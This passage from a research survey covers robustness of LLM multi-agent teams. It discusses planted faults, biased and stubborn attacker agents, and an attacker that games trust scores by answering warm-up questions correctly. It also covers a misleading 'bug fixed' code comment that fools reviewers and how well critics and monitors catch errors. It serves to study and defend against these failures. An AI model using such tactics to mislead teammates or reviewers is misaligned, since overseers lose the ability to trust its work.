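The last handoff was by far the most sensitive to faults. This agrees with the arithmetic of chains, in which an error in the last position always survives. The logs show how teams could recover from earlier faults. In these tasks, the team collects data tables in a loop of tool calls. In the pipeline and the hierarchy, 110 DeepSeek runs lost an observation. Of these, 82 received another table later, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs that received no later table failed. After the evidence handoff, the loop had finished, and no run made another tool call.

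On the Reddit, software repair and office work tasks, every matched run failed when the request or the observation was lost, because no later step fetched the information again. The number of agents after a fault therefore matters less than whether one of them can still get the missing information. The flat team's extra link likewise helped only when the fault came after the Worker had produced its evidence. When evidence was lost at the last handoff, the link raised the success rate by 66.5 points over the pipeline, but for faults at earlier stages the difference was less than 0.7 points.

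Zhou and colleagues also tried changing the model instead of the connections between agents. On the 1,408 faults they could compare across all models and teams, changing the model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of the failed runs, while switching to the flat team rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. Changing the model helped less because even a better model can't use a message that never reaches it.

### Failures without a warning

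A lost message usually stops the work or causes a timeout, so somebody notices. A damaged message can pass as normal. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the fault causes no immediate rejection or stop and the run fails later. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the share depended strongly on the fault:

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Incomplete but readable message | 76.2% |
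| Altered meaning | 26.3% |
| Outdated message sent again | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

The flat team's extra link barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of the pipeline's runs and 16.6% of the flat team's. Because the flat team failed much less often overall, silent failures made up half of its failures. A second copy of the evidence helps an agent that knows it has received nothing, but an agent that has received something plausible has to notice that the two copies differ and then decide which to believe.

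Which fault was worse also depended on the task. In the flat team, altered messages made 99.6% of online shopping runs fail but only 3.1% of software repair runs. Incomplete messages made 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of repair runs fail. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to what each workflow needs for its final decision, which for software repair is a complete set of evidence.

### Repairs and their limits

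In a separate study of 1,098 runs, the researchers tested two protections. Execution-side protection resends lost messages and drops duplicates. Evidence protection checks whether the content is complete and consistent, and fetches the information again if it isn't. Execution-side protection raised success under lost and duplicate messages from 0% to 100%. Evidence protection raised it from 55.6% to 100% for incomplete messages and from 50.0% to 100% for evidence whose identity had been altered. Of 106 failures without protection, execution-side protection fixed 67.9% and evidence protection fixed the other 32.1%, with no overlap.

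Recovery depends on a source that the fault hasn't reached. With both protections on, the pipeline succeeded in all 18 runs when only the first evidence handoff was corrupted, and in none when the corruption also reached the repeat deliveries. The flat team recovered in that second condition through its direct link, but failed in all 18 runs when the corruption reached the link as well. Checking the original web page again repairs the error, but forwarding more copies of the corrupted evidence does not, however many agents do it.

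The protections also removed errors that do not show up in success rates. In one set of flat-team runs, every faulted run succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. With evidence protection, no agent accepted incorrect evidence, and the success rate stayed the same.

Both protections assume a sound Worker and would probably not help against one with rewritten instructions.

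### Faults in the instructions

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 types of fault, including impossible plans, forgotten information and wrong tool calls. Some of the faults corrupt the instructions that tell an agent what its job is or whom to believe, which neither study above does. The researchers insert faults by rewriting prompts or agents' outputs, or by rerouting messages. Their robustness score is the number of tasks a team solves under a fault divided by the number it solves without one. They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 in MetaGPT, Camel and Table-Critic, a team that answers questions about tables and has a judge that returns faulty work for revision.

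| Fault | MetaGPT (pipeline) | Table-Critic (loop with a judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that the team cannot carry out | 43.8% to 55.9% | above 89% |
| Unclear or merged roles | 24.0% to 31.7% | 79.3% to 91.1% |
| Order to trust another agent unconditionally | as low as 0% | 6.3% to 70.6% |
| Contradictory or vague task | 13.7% at most | 16.7% to 40.5% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that a loop neutralises more than 40% of the faults that make a linear workflow collapse. The loop explains some of the gap because it can return work to an agent that can fix it. But the linear system, MetaGPT, wrote programs, while the looped one, Table-Critic, read tables, so the two differed in task as well as structure.

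The 0% for blind trust is puzzling. An order to trust a colleague adds no error by itself, and without faults MetaGPT solved 99% of the programming problems with GPT-5 and 89% with DeepSeek-V3. For every task to fail, either almost every program must normally contain an error that the pipeline's checks catch, or the inserted order must have disrupted something else. Jia and colleagues interpret the result as errors passing down the pipeline uncaught. In Table-Critic, the same order lowered the stronger model's score more. GPT-5 scored 6.3%, against 70.6% for DeepSeek-V3, because it followed the order more strictly.

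Corrupted tasks were the hardest to recover from in both teams. In one example from *MAS-FIRE*, the original request is for a 10% discount on orders over $100, and the corrupted version adds a maximum discount of $5, although 10% of such an order is always at least $10. A coder can reasonably apply the $5 cap and write a working function that doesn't do what the original request asked for. No agent still has that request, so a later agent can learn what it was only by asking the user.

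Later agents can use information lost from one agent's output if it still exists elsewhere. When Jia and colleagues deleted essential details from an agent's output, MetaGPT still scored above 90% because its agents share a pool of earlier messages. Camel, which has no such pool, fell to about 67%. Repeated and misdirected messages did little harm in MetaGPT, which scored above 93% because its software filters them before any agent reads them.

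### Faults in the model's replies

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built AgentChaos, a tool that intercepts the replies an agent gets from its language model. It can introduce 65 faults, including server errors, timeouts, empty replies, garbled text and replies cut to 30% of their length. A fault can occur once, on every call, at random, or on the first three calls. Nine target particular positions in the run, but the project page gives no results by position.

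MapCoder, a pipeline that writes programs, lost an average of 48.6 points on HumanEval across the faults when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three other teams, which debate, converse or revise their own organisation, lost 18 to 24 points with the same model. MapCoder also lost the most with three other models, 46 to 49 points.

According to the project page, the teams rank in the same order with all four models, but its figures show this only for MapCoder, which always came last. EvoMAC, the team that revises its own organisation, lost the least performance with Claude and the second most with each of the other models. The average also combines missing replies with wrong ones, so a pipeline that cannot retry would look fragile for reasons unrelated to its one-way order.

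In these tests too, the most harmful faults were those that looked normal. Agents usually detected server errors and timeouts and tried again, but they treated truncated replies as complete and passed them on. Truncation caused the largest drop in scores, and attempts to identify it as the cause of a failure were right only 4.3% of the time. Developers tended to blame the model's ability instead.

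## A biased or stubborn agent under majority vote and under a single decider

In most of the pipelines above, the last agent decided the team's answer, so an error that reached it was final. Under a majority vote, most of the agents have to adopt an error before it becomes the team's answer. Comparing the two decision rules therefore requires measuring both how many agents change their answers and how often the team's answer changes with them.

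### One sexist reply in five networks

Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, took both measurements. Their teams of five agents read a personal record and answered a yes-or-no question about the person: whether they earn more than $50,000, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, or whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. Each task had 1,000 records, half of them about women, and the right answer was yes for half of the women and half of the men. All five agents saw the same record and ran on the same model. The researchers ran the tests on each of five open models, three from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Google's Gemma family.

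The researchers planted the error by replacing an agent's reply with a fixed one. The fixed reply answered yes for every man and no for every woman and gave a blunt reason, for example that women are well known not to earn that much. The agent was otherwise normal. If its turn came again, it wrote its own answer, with the biased reply in its history.

| Network | Course of the work | Who decides |
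|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | All five answer alone, then revise twice after reading the other four | majority vote |
| Mesh | The same, but each agent reads only three others | majority vote |
| Star | The hub answers, four workers answer after reading it, the hub answers again | hub |
| Chain | Each agent answers after reading the one before it | fifth agent |
| Cycle | A chain, after which the first agent reads the fifth and answers again | first agent |

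The researchers ran each team with and without the biased reply and counted the decisions that differed. Even a team that fully adopted the bias would change only about 50% of its decisions, because the biased reply already agrees with the other half if a model says yes equally often for men and women.

The next table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, the model that followed the bias most, averaged over the three tasks.

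| Network | Source of the biased reply | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | one to three agents | few |
| Fully connected | four agents | 12% of all later decisions |
| Mesh | four agents | 10% of all later decisions |
| Star | hub | 27% of the workers' decisions, 22% of the hub's final ones |
| Star | one to three workers | almost none of the hub's final decisions |
| Star | four workers | 13.5% of the hub's final decisions |
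| Chain | first agent | 25% of the second agent's decisions |
| Chain | second agent | 32% of the third agent's decisions |
| Cycle | fourth agent | 28% of the final decisions |
| Cycle | fifth agent | 14% of the final decisions |

In a chain, one biased reply changed the next agent's decision more than twice as often as four biased replies did in a fully connected team. The effect faded along the chain, so a biased agent did the most harm near the end. With Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the share of changed decisions rose from 17% when the first agent was biased to 30% when the fourth was.

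The damage to fairness followed the same pattern. The researchers compared how often men and women received a yes when yes was the right answer. With Qwen3-8B, the gap between the two rates grew by up to 0.70 in the chain and 0.61 in the cycle. In the fully connected team, it grew by at most 0.25, with four biased agents.

Not every changed decision followed the bias. Gemma-4-26B-A4B often moved away from it in the chain and the cycle. Gemma-4-12B changed up to 20% of the final decisions in the chain with hardly any effect on the gap between men and women, because its changes went in both directions. The researchers also planted random answers with ordinary reasons in teams of Qwen3-8B. These often changed more decisions than the sexist answers did, but in no particular direction. An unexpected answer from a colleague is therefore enough to make the model change its decisions, but the direction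 of the change depends on what the answer says. Some models' decisions vary even with nothing planted. In the chain and the cycle, 16% to 39% of Qwen3.5-9B's decisions differed between two clean runs, so the researchers couldn't attribute its changes there to the bias.

### How much of the difference the vote explains

The two networks that decided by vote were also the two steadiest. The vote's effect can be partly checked because the researchers recorded both the agents' decisions before the vote and the team's decision after it. When they replaced four agents' replies in the second round in the mesh, 10% of the agents' decisions changed but only 5% of the team's, so the vote removed about half of the effect. Even before the vote, though, the mesh agents had changed far fewer decisions than the agents in the chain, so most of the difference must come from something else.

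A 5% change is still large for a majority vote. If all five agents had agreed at first and each had independently changed its answer in 10% of cases, the majority would have changed in fewer than 1%. So here too, copies of one model evidently don't act independently.

Agents in the voting networks also answer alone first and see that answer when they revise, whereas agents in the chain have no earlier answer to return to. Comparing the chain with the cycle is the best test of whether this matters, because a single agent decides in both. That agent reads a biased reply directly in both, from the fourth agent in the chain and from the fifth in the cycle. But the cycle's deciding agent has already answered once, and it changed its decision much less. The final decision was steadier in the cycle than in the chain for every model and every position of the biased agent.

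Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the cycle's first agent can recognise crude bias when it comes directly from the fifth agent, but that the fifth agent puts the fourth's bias into more reasonable words. This would explain why 14% of decisions changed when the fifth agent was biased and 28% when the fourth was. It doesn't explain why the chain's last agent, which also reads the crude version, resists it less. An agent probably needs its own answer before it can notice that a colleague's answer doesn't fit the record.

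The star also helps to separate how strongly an agent reacts to biased replies from how much its decision counts. When all four workers give the biased reply, the hub reads four biased answers beside its own earlier one, as does the fifth agent in a fully connected team when the other four are biased. The hub changed 13.5% of its decisions. The fifth agent's rate stayed well below the 16.5% measured for the four agents whose replies were replaced. The two agents thus seem to react about equally strongly, but the hub's reaction becomes the team's answer, while the fifth agent's is one vote of five. Rescoring the fully connected runs as if one agent had decided would have tested this directly.

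Bertalanič and Fortuna rescored finished runs in this way, but without a planted error. They compared a plain majority vote with votes weighted by each agent's stated confidence or by the probability that the model gave its answer, among other rules. No rule moved accuracy by more than about 5 points, and the average shift was below 1.3 points on every task. They didn't test a judge that reads the agents' arguments, which would have required new model calls. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a language model read the logs of a debate and could overrule the majority, and the results were worse than with the majority vote alone. The paper attributes this to the judge having the same blind spots as the debaters. A judge might do better against a planted falsehood, because that error doesn't come from the model's own blind spots.

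*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in fact-checking tasks. Teams with a central agent decided immediately, but their accuracy depended heavily on that agent's competence. Teams without one were more robust, but adding links between agents made them agree faster and could lead them to a confident but wrong answer.

### A formula for stubborn agents

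Chataigner and colleagues' biased agent erred once and then behaved normally. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied an attacker that never gives in. They describe the other agents with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which two social scientists published in 1990 to explain how people in a group revise their opinions. In this model, an agent's new belief is a weighted mix of its starting belief, its current belief and the beliefs of its neighbours:

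bᵢ(t+1) = γ sᵢ + (1 − γ) × [α bᵢ(t) + (1 − α) Σⱼ wⱼ bⱼ(t)]

Here bᵢ(t) is the probability that agent *i* gives to a particular answer in round *t*, and sᵢ is its starting belief. The stubbornness γ is how strongly that starting belief influences the agent, and it stays the same in every round. The weight α is how strongly the agent holds on to its current belief. The weights wⱼ are how much attention it gives each neighbour, and they add up to 1.

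The network determines whose beliefs the sum includes. A worker in a star network has only one neighbour, the hub, so its sum is the hub's belief. The hub's sum is a weighted average of all the workers' beliefs. In a fully connected team, every agent averages the beliefs of all the others.

In an example with four agents, one is an attacker that always assigns probability 1 to a false answer. The other three start at 0. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, a normal agent gives weight 0.2 to its starting belief, 0.4 to its current belief and 0.4 to its neighbours, split equally among them.

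If the attacker is the hub, each worker moves to 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 in the first round and to 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.56 in the second.

In the fully connected team, the average belief of each normal agent's neighbours is 1/3 at first, so the agent's own belief becomes 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.13. In the second round, the neighbours' average rises to 0.42 because the other two normal agents have also moved to 0.13. The agent's new belief is 0.4 × 0.13 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.22.

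If the attacker is a worker, the hub moves to 0.13 in the first round, while the other two workers stay at 0 because they have heard only the hub's first view. After the second round, the hub is at 0.19 and the other two workers are at 0.05.

| Attacker's position | Average belief after round 1 | After round 2 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Any agent in a fully connected team | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
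| Worker in a star | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The averages cover the three normal agents. The pull of the starting belief keeps the long-run values below 1. If γ is 0, a single agent that never changes its view eventually converts every agent it can reach in any of these networks, and the network affects only how long this takes.

The formula also predicts that a larger team is safer if it is fully connected, but not if the attacker is the hub. With twenty agents and the same weights, the belief in a fully connected team would settle at about 0.10 instead of 0.40, because each agent would hear from eighteen normal colleagues. With the attacker as hub, it would still settle at 0.67, because each worker hears only from the hub.

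### How well the formula fits real agents

Abedini and colleagues tested the formula on six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Teams of four, six or eight agents discussed 100 questions from CommonsenseQA and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request. In each of ten rounds, every agent gave a probability for each possible answer. The attacker defended a wrong answer chosen at random. The most forceful version of its instructions told it to persuade 60% of the others and question the competence of anyone who disagreed.

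The researchers then fitted the formula's weights to the reported beliefs. The formula accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the questions. When they fitted the weights only to rounds 0 to 7 and used them to predict the last three rounds, it accounted for 77% to 97%. In both tests, the fit was weakest for Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model.

Predicting the last three rounds is an easy test, however. The researchers note that beliefs usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round 7 might do almost as well. The effect of the attacker's position is better evidence, because if the normal agents are all alike, the formula predicts, whatever the weights, that an attacker does the most harm as the hub, less in a fully connected team, and the least as a worker.

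The measured order was the same. The researchers counted normal agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, using only questions that the whole team got right without an attacker. In teams of six, averaged over all models, this happened to 65% of agents with the attacker as hub, 33% in the fully connected team and 24% with the attacker as a worker. (The long-run values in the example are close to these figures only by accident, because its weights are arbitrary.)

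The share of false messages each agent reads, which may also explain some of NetSafe's results, predicts the same order without a formula. If the hub is the attacker, each worker reads only the attacker's messages, but if a worker is the attacker, only the hub reads them.

The measured percentages describe individual agents, as NetSafe's do, so the team's answer would depend on the decision rule. If an attacking hub decides alone, the answer is wrong on every question, even though a third of the workers still have the right one. A majority vote would correct some of those answers, but probably not most, because on average more than three of the five workers switched. In the fully connected team, fewer than two normal agents switched on average, so a vote would usually give the right answer unless they switched on the same questions.

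### Trust scores and how an attacker can earn them

The formula suggests adding normal agents, making them more stubborn, or having them pay less attention to the attacker. Growing the team from four to eight agents generally lowered the attacker's success, though the drop was smallest when the attacker was the hub. Instructions that made normal agents more persuasive and stubborn also helped most models, but the researchers warn that stubborn agents reject good advice as well as bad.

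To make the other agents pay less attention to the attacker, the researchers gave each agent a trust score based on its answers to questions with known answers. Each message shows its sender's score, and the other agents are instructed to add up the scores behind each option and choose the one with the highest total instead of the one with the most votes. In the warm-up version, each agent answers ten test questions before the real work. Its score is the square of its accuracy (0.64 for 80% correct) and stays fixed afterward. In the random-check version, all agents start at 0.5, and the system updates their scores using a randomly chosen fifth of the real questions.

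The table shows the share of normal agents that the attacker misled, averaged over the three positions and both sets of questions.

| Model | No scores | Warm-up | Random checks | Warm-up, attacker games it | Warm-up plus random checks, attacker games it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 35% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 5% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
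| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 16% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up worked well for every model against an attacker that is always wrong. But an attacker that answers the warm-up questions correctly gets a score near 1, often higher than that of honest agents that make mistakes, and every agent then gives its vote the most weight. GPT-OSS-120B resisted best without scores, yet the attacker misled 95% of its agents once it had a high score. The instruction to follow the scores seems to have overridden the model's own judgement.

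Random checks after the warm-up repaired much of this damage, but for three of the five models the attacker still did better than it had without any scores. The researchers call this the worst case, since a real attacker might not know which questions count towards its score. The checks also need a central owner who already knows some of the answers, which is realistic for quizzes but much less so for open-ended work.

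### Why each network needs its own clean baseline

Abedini and colleagues count only questions that the team solves without an attacker, so they don't blame the attacker for the network's ordinary failures. The results in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) illustrate how much this matters.

Their four agents, each running on a different model, played a Stag Hunt, in which each player chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each earns 10 points. Otherwise the stag hunters earn nothing and each hare hunter earns 3. Before choosing, every player sends a non-binding, one-word message. Each game lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran twenty games in each condition.

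The adversary was a fixed program that always sent the word "stag" and always hunted the hare. One such player makes a successful stag hunt impossible in any network because the game requires unanimity, so the researchers measured how often the honest players still chose the stag. When all players could hear each other, 98% did so in the first round and 43% in the second, after they had seen the adversary hunt the hare. The average over all five rounds was 50%.

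In a star, the average was 27.7% with the adversary as a worker and 13.3% with the adversary as the hub. El Mir and colleagues conclude that the star compounds the damage. But the star had little cooperation to lose, as the clean runs show:

| Network and adversary | Without adversary | With adversary | Drop in points | Share of baseline lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears everyone | 89% | 50% | 39 | 44% |
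| Star, adversary is a worker | 23.8% | 27.7% | −3.9 | none |
| Star, adversary is the hub | 23.8% | 13.3% | 10.5 | 44% |

With an adversary, the star scored far worse than the fully connected team, but its score fell by far fewer points from the baseline. An adversary at the hub reduced the star's score by exactly the same proportion as an adversary reduced the fully connected team's. Any damage from an adversary among the workers was too small for the researchers to detect with twenty games. If the adversary were placed at random in the star, it would be the hub in one game out of four, and cooperation would average 24.1%, almost the same as with no adversary.

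The star's low baseline came largely from the prompt. In the runs behind the 23.8%, the researchers told each worker that it could see only the hub's message and asked it to consider what the unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. In a second version, they hid the same messages without saying so, removed the number of players from the prompt, and hid the past actions of players whom an agent couldn't see. Cooperation in the star rose to 88%. In a ring, where each player hears two others, it rose from 35% to 100%.

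El Mir and colleagues conjecture that agents who know about hidden messages worry about the intentions behind them. The question about safety could have caused much of that worry by itself. Wording also mattered when nothing was hidden. The fully connected team cooperated 82% of the time under the first version and 100% under the second.

The paper doesn't state which version it used for the star games with an adversary. It says the star suppresses cooperation, which is true only of the first version, so it probably used that one. If it used the second, the right baseline would be 88%, and the adversary would have caused a drop of 60 to 75 points.

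The choice of models also affected the baseline. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 usually stopped cooperating for good after one betrayal, whereas Qwen and Llama usually tried again. The same split appeared in the ring without an adversary, when players knew they couldn't see every message. Llama chose the stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, but Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 chose it only 7% and 8% of the time. Since a hunt needs all four players, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 made nearly every hunt fail.

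In this game, a fall in cooperation doesn't always hurt the honest players. Once one player is certain to hunt the hare, another who keeps choosing the stag earns nothing, while one who switches to the hare earns 3 points a round. With an adversary present, the honest players averaged 1.5 points per round in the fully connected team, 2.2 in the star with an honest hub, and 2.6 in the star with an adversarial hub, which had the least cooperation.

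## Whether a reviewer catches the planted error

A vote or a judge can only choose among answers the agents have already written. A reviewer works earlier and can send a piece of work back, or change it, before another agent uses it. But having a reviewer doesn't guarantee that a team will catch an error. Xie and colleagues planted their outdated notice in six frameworks, all of which included a reviewer or a tester, and in five of them every agent adopted the notice. In studies that measured reviewers directly, results ranged from near-complete recovery to verdicts hardly better than chance.

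### Two remedies for a faulty coder

The other agents in a team repair part of the damage even without special instructions. Huang and colleagues gave their programming problems to a single GPT-3.5 agent, which solved 58.4% of them when it worked normally, 15.2% when they edited its output and 3.9% when they rewrote its role. The six teams with one faulty member averaged 39.1% when that member's output was edited and 44.9% when its role was rewritten.

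The researchers then added two forms of checking. The Challenger is text added to every agent's instructions. It warns that a "vicious agent" has joined the team and will produce wrong results on purpose, and it tells the agent to label each incoming message safe or unsafe before doing its own job. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, reads it with the conversation so far, and rewrites any message in which it finds a deliberate error.

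Self-collaboration, the chain of analyst, coder and tester, got these scores on GPT-3.5:

| Planted error | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder's role rewritten | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Coder's messages edited | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The 96.4% recovery in the paper's abstract is the result for both remedies together in the middle row. In that row, the Challenger alone recovered 83% of the loss and the Inspector 95%. With edited messages, the Challenger alone recovered 88% and the Inspector 76%. The better single remedy therefore depended on how the error was introduced, but the gaps are only six or seven of the 164 problems, and Huang and colleagues draw no conclusion from them.

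They also tried the remedies on Camel, whose score fell from 62.2 to 29.3 when they edited the Assistant's messages. They report that every remedy raised both teams' scores again. With no errors planted, Camel scored 62.2 with the Challenger, 61.0 with the Inspector and 63.8 with both, so the remedies made little difference.

These reviewers had an easier job than most because both prompts mention vicious agents. In the main experiments, the normal agents were not told about a faulty colleague. Some of the recovery may come from the warning and not from the extra checking. A developer who used the Challenger in ordinary work would always have to give the same warning, which would usually be false. The top row suggests that a false warning does little harm in programming, since Self-collaboration lost 1.6 points, or about three problems.

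The planted bugs were also of a kind that a careful reader can find. Huang and colleagues sorted 80 of the bugs that AutoInject put into programs, and 43 were arithmetic mistakes or wrong boundaries, such as a loop that stops one step early. The programs are short functions, so an Inspector that can solve the problem can write the function again, in which case it acts as a second coder.

### A comment that the bug is fixed

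In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a function should report whether a running balance ever falls below zero, but a wrong line makes it return "false" when that happens. Another agent read the code and pointed to a bug in that part of the program. When the same wrong line had a comment saying the bug had been corrected, the agent replied that the code looked good.

The researchers write that such a comment could mislead all six frameworks, and that the agents with rewritten roles used the trick. They don't report how often it worked, and the example comes from models of the GPT-3.5 generation. They attribute the effect to a tendency to trust natural language over code. The agent could read both the program and the author's statement about it, and it relied on the statement. A reviewer in a team is often in this position, because work usually arrives with its author's explanation of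 why it is right.

### Newer models as judges of finished code

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and today's coding agents may review much better. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model received 20 requests in a row to change a real software project, starting each time from the code it had left after the previous request. Every request opened a new conversation, so the agent inherited the code but no memory of writing it, much as a late agent in a pipeline inherits the work of earlier ones.

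The researchers built 280 such series from the histories of 140 open-source projects. They planted no errors and instead used tests based on the developers' own to find the agents' mistakes. The agents saw neither the tests nor the results. They completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the series ended with a project that passed every test.

To test reviewers, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation that the same model had written for the same request. All ten models then judged all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

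Seven of the ten models, including the four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Cuadron and Gupta rate each reviewer with Youden's J, the share of wrong work it rejects minus the share of correct work it rejects. J is 0 for a reviewer that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, and no model exceeded 0.15. With equal numbers of right and wrong items, a reviewer's accuracy is (1 + J) / 2, so no model was right more than 57.5% of the time.

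Part of the explanation is that the agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, so the reviewers saw only mistakes that a similar model had overlooked. For nine of the ten models, the most common cause of failure was breaking something unrelated to the request, which a reviewer can't see by comparing the new code with the request. Some verdicts may also be unfair to the reviewers, because language models wrote the requests from the hidden tests and no human has yet checked the requests for missing requirements.

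### One message that the work has failed

An agent that can't find a mistake may still be able to repair it once it knows that there is one. Cuadron and Gupta call submitted work that fails its hidden tests a silent miss. After each miss, they sent the agent a message that verification had failed, without any detail, and gave it one round to repair the work. The agents repaired a third to a half of their misses. (In the introduction, the researchers give a tenth to a third, so the exact share is uncertain.)

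Without the message, the agents repaired 8% to 30% of the newly failing tests during the next request, depending on the model. With it, they repaired 28% to 60%. Starting fresh on the same code without the message didn't help, so the improvement came from the information in the message.

When every failed request triggered the message, the share of series that ended correctly rose from 51% to 59% on average, and by 1 to 22 points for individual models. This took 47 to 294 extra model calls per series. Agents that searched for an unnamed mistake also broke other things. The share of series in which a previously passing test later failed rose by 3 to 9 points.

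Repeating the message had limited value. Over eight rounds, the share of their misses that GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired rose from 30% to 54–59%, and no round after the fourth added more than 3 points. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as sending three messages that didn't name them.

The message was always true in these runs because it came from the hidden tests. To measure the effect of false alarms, the researchers also rejected correct work at random in 100 series with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The work still passed after about 98% of these needless repair rounds. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of completed series by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the gain.

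These numbers give a rough estimate of what would happen if one of the ten models, rather than the tests, triggered the message. A strict reviewer rejects about half of the correct work, and false alarms at that rate removed most of the benefit. It would also let some wrong work through. A lenient reviewer would send the message for at most 23% of the mistakes. A model's verdict on finished code is therefore a poor substitute for the tests.

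### Seventeen ways to add a check

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of building checks into a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and decides when its work is finished. Like Cuadron and Gupta, they planted no errors and measured how many of the agents' own failures each design prevented. They tested seven coding models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on about 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software. They planned three runs per model and task.

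The designs fall into four groups:

- Initial instructions tell the agent to run its product, inspect the output and fix defects.
- Reminders repeat this during the work, either every few turns or after the agent has changed a file.
- Completion gates stop the agent when it tries to finish and tell it to inspect its changes, run checks or keep working because the result isn't good enough.
- Independent review brings in a critic, a separate model that starts with an empty context. It can run its own checks in the agent's workspace but can't change the work. It returns its findings to the agent, which decides what to repair.

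Without a check, the agents solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks. The next table shows the average change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, and the cost of an agent with the check as a multiple of its cost without it.

| Design | Variants | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
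| Initial instructions | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03 to 1.08 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Reminders | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90 to 1.12 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Completion gates | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60 to 1.76 for gates that reject the work | 1.48 to 1.56 for gates that reject the work |
| Independent critic | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

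The critic was the only design whose every variant improved the average by more than a few points on both sets of tasks, and it added little to the cost. It ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, which is cheaper than most of the models it checked. Each average rests on roughly 600 runs, so chance can easily move it by two or three points. The ranking of the four critics is therefore weak evidence of which is best, but their lead over the initial instructions is more reliable.

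Zhang and colleagues also had people compare versions of 18 visual and interactive products, such as playable games, without knowing which version had gone through a check. The versions with a critic won more often than they lost, by 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points. The margin was −3.2 points for versions with initial instructions or reminders and +2.7 points for those with a gate.

Still, the critics did not prevent most failures. On Terminal-Bench, the agents failed about 45% of tasks without a check, so a gain of 5.9 to 9.5 points removes between a seventh and a fifth of those failures. The share on SWE-bench is similar. Both are far below the 96.4% that Huang and colleagues recovered after planting bugs in short functions.

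A cheap critic helped even though much stronger models judged finished code hardly better than chance, because a critic can give the agent a test case to run, while a bare verdict is useful only if it is right. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max had to translate a program into Python from COBOL, an old language for business software. Its own comparisons found no difference between the two versions. The critic tried a subtraction with a result below zero and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign, which the COBOL version left out. The agent reproduced the discrepancy and fixed it. If the critic had been wrong, the agent could have found that out by running the same test.

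Additional critics helped less than the first. In one design, a single critic raised the score on Terminal-Bench from 56.8% to 62.7%. Four critics working in parallel raised it to 65.8%, and four successive rounds of review raised it to 66.1%. Because all the critics ran on the same model, they probably overlooked many of the same faults.

### What a reviewer can see and do

Agents' own tests are weak protection because they come from the same understanding of the task as the work itself. Cuadron and Gupta found that these tests barely lowered the chance of a miss. The tests their reviewers used failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 4% to 19% of the pairs. Being able to run the work isn't enough if the reviewer doesn't know the right result. The leap-year tester, who tried 2023 and 2024, had the same problem.

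A reviewer with an empty context at least doesn't start from the reasoning of the agent it reviews. Zhang and colleagues tested whether seeing that reasoning does harm. Two of their critics began from the task alone, and two also used the agent's assumptions and claims as a guide. On Terminal-Bench, the task-only critics did about a point better. On SWE-bench, they did 1.5 points better when the critics saw only the changes and 2.2 points worse when the critics saw the full record of the agent's work. Using the agent's claims therefore did not consistently make the critics worse, although a single comment had fooled the agents in Huang and colleagues' frameworks. A critic that can run the program can test the claim that a bug is fixed, whereas an agent that only reads has to compare the claim with other text.

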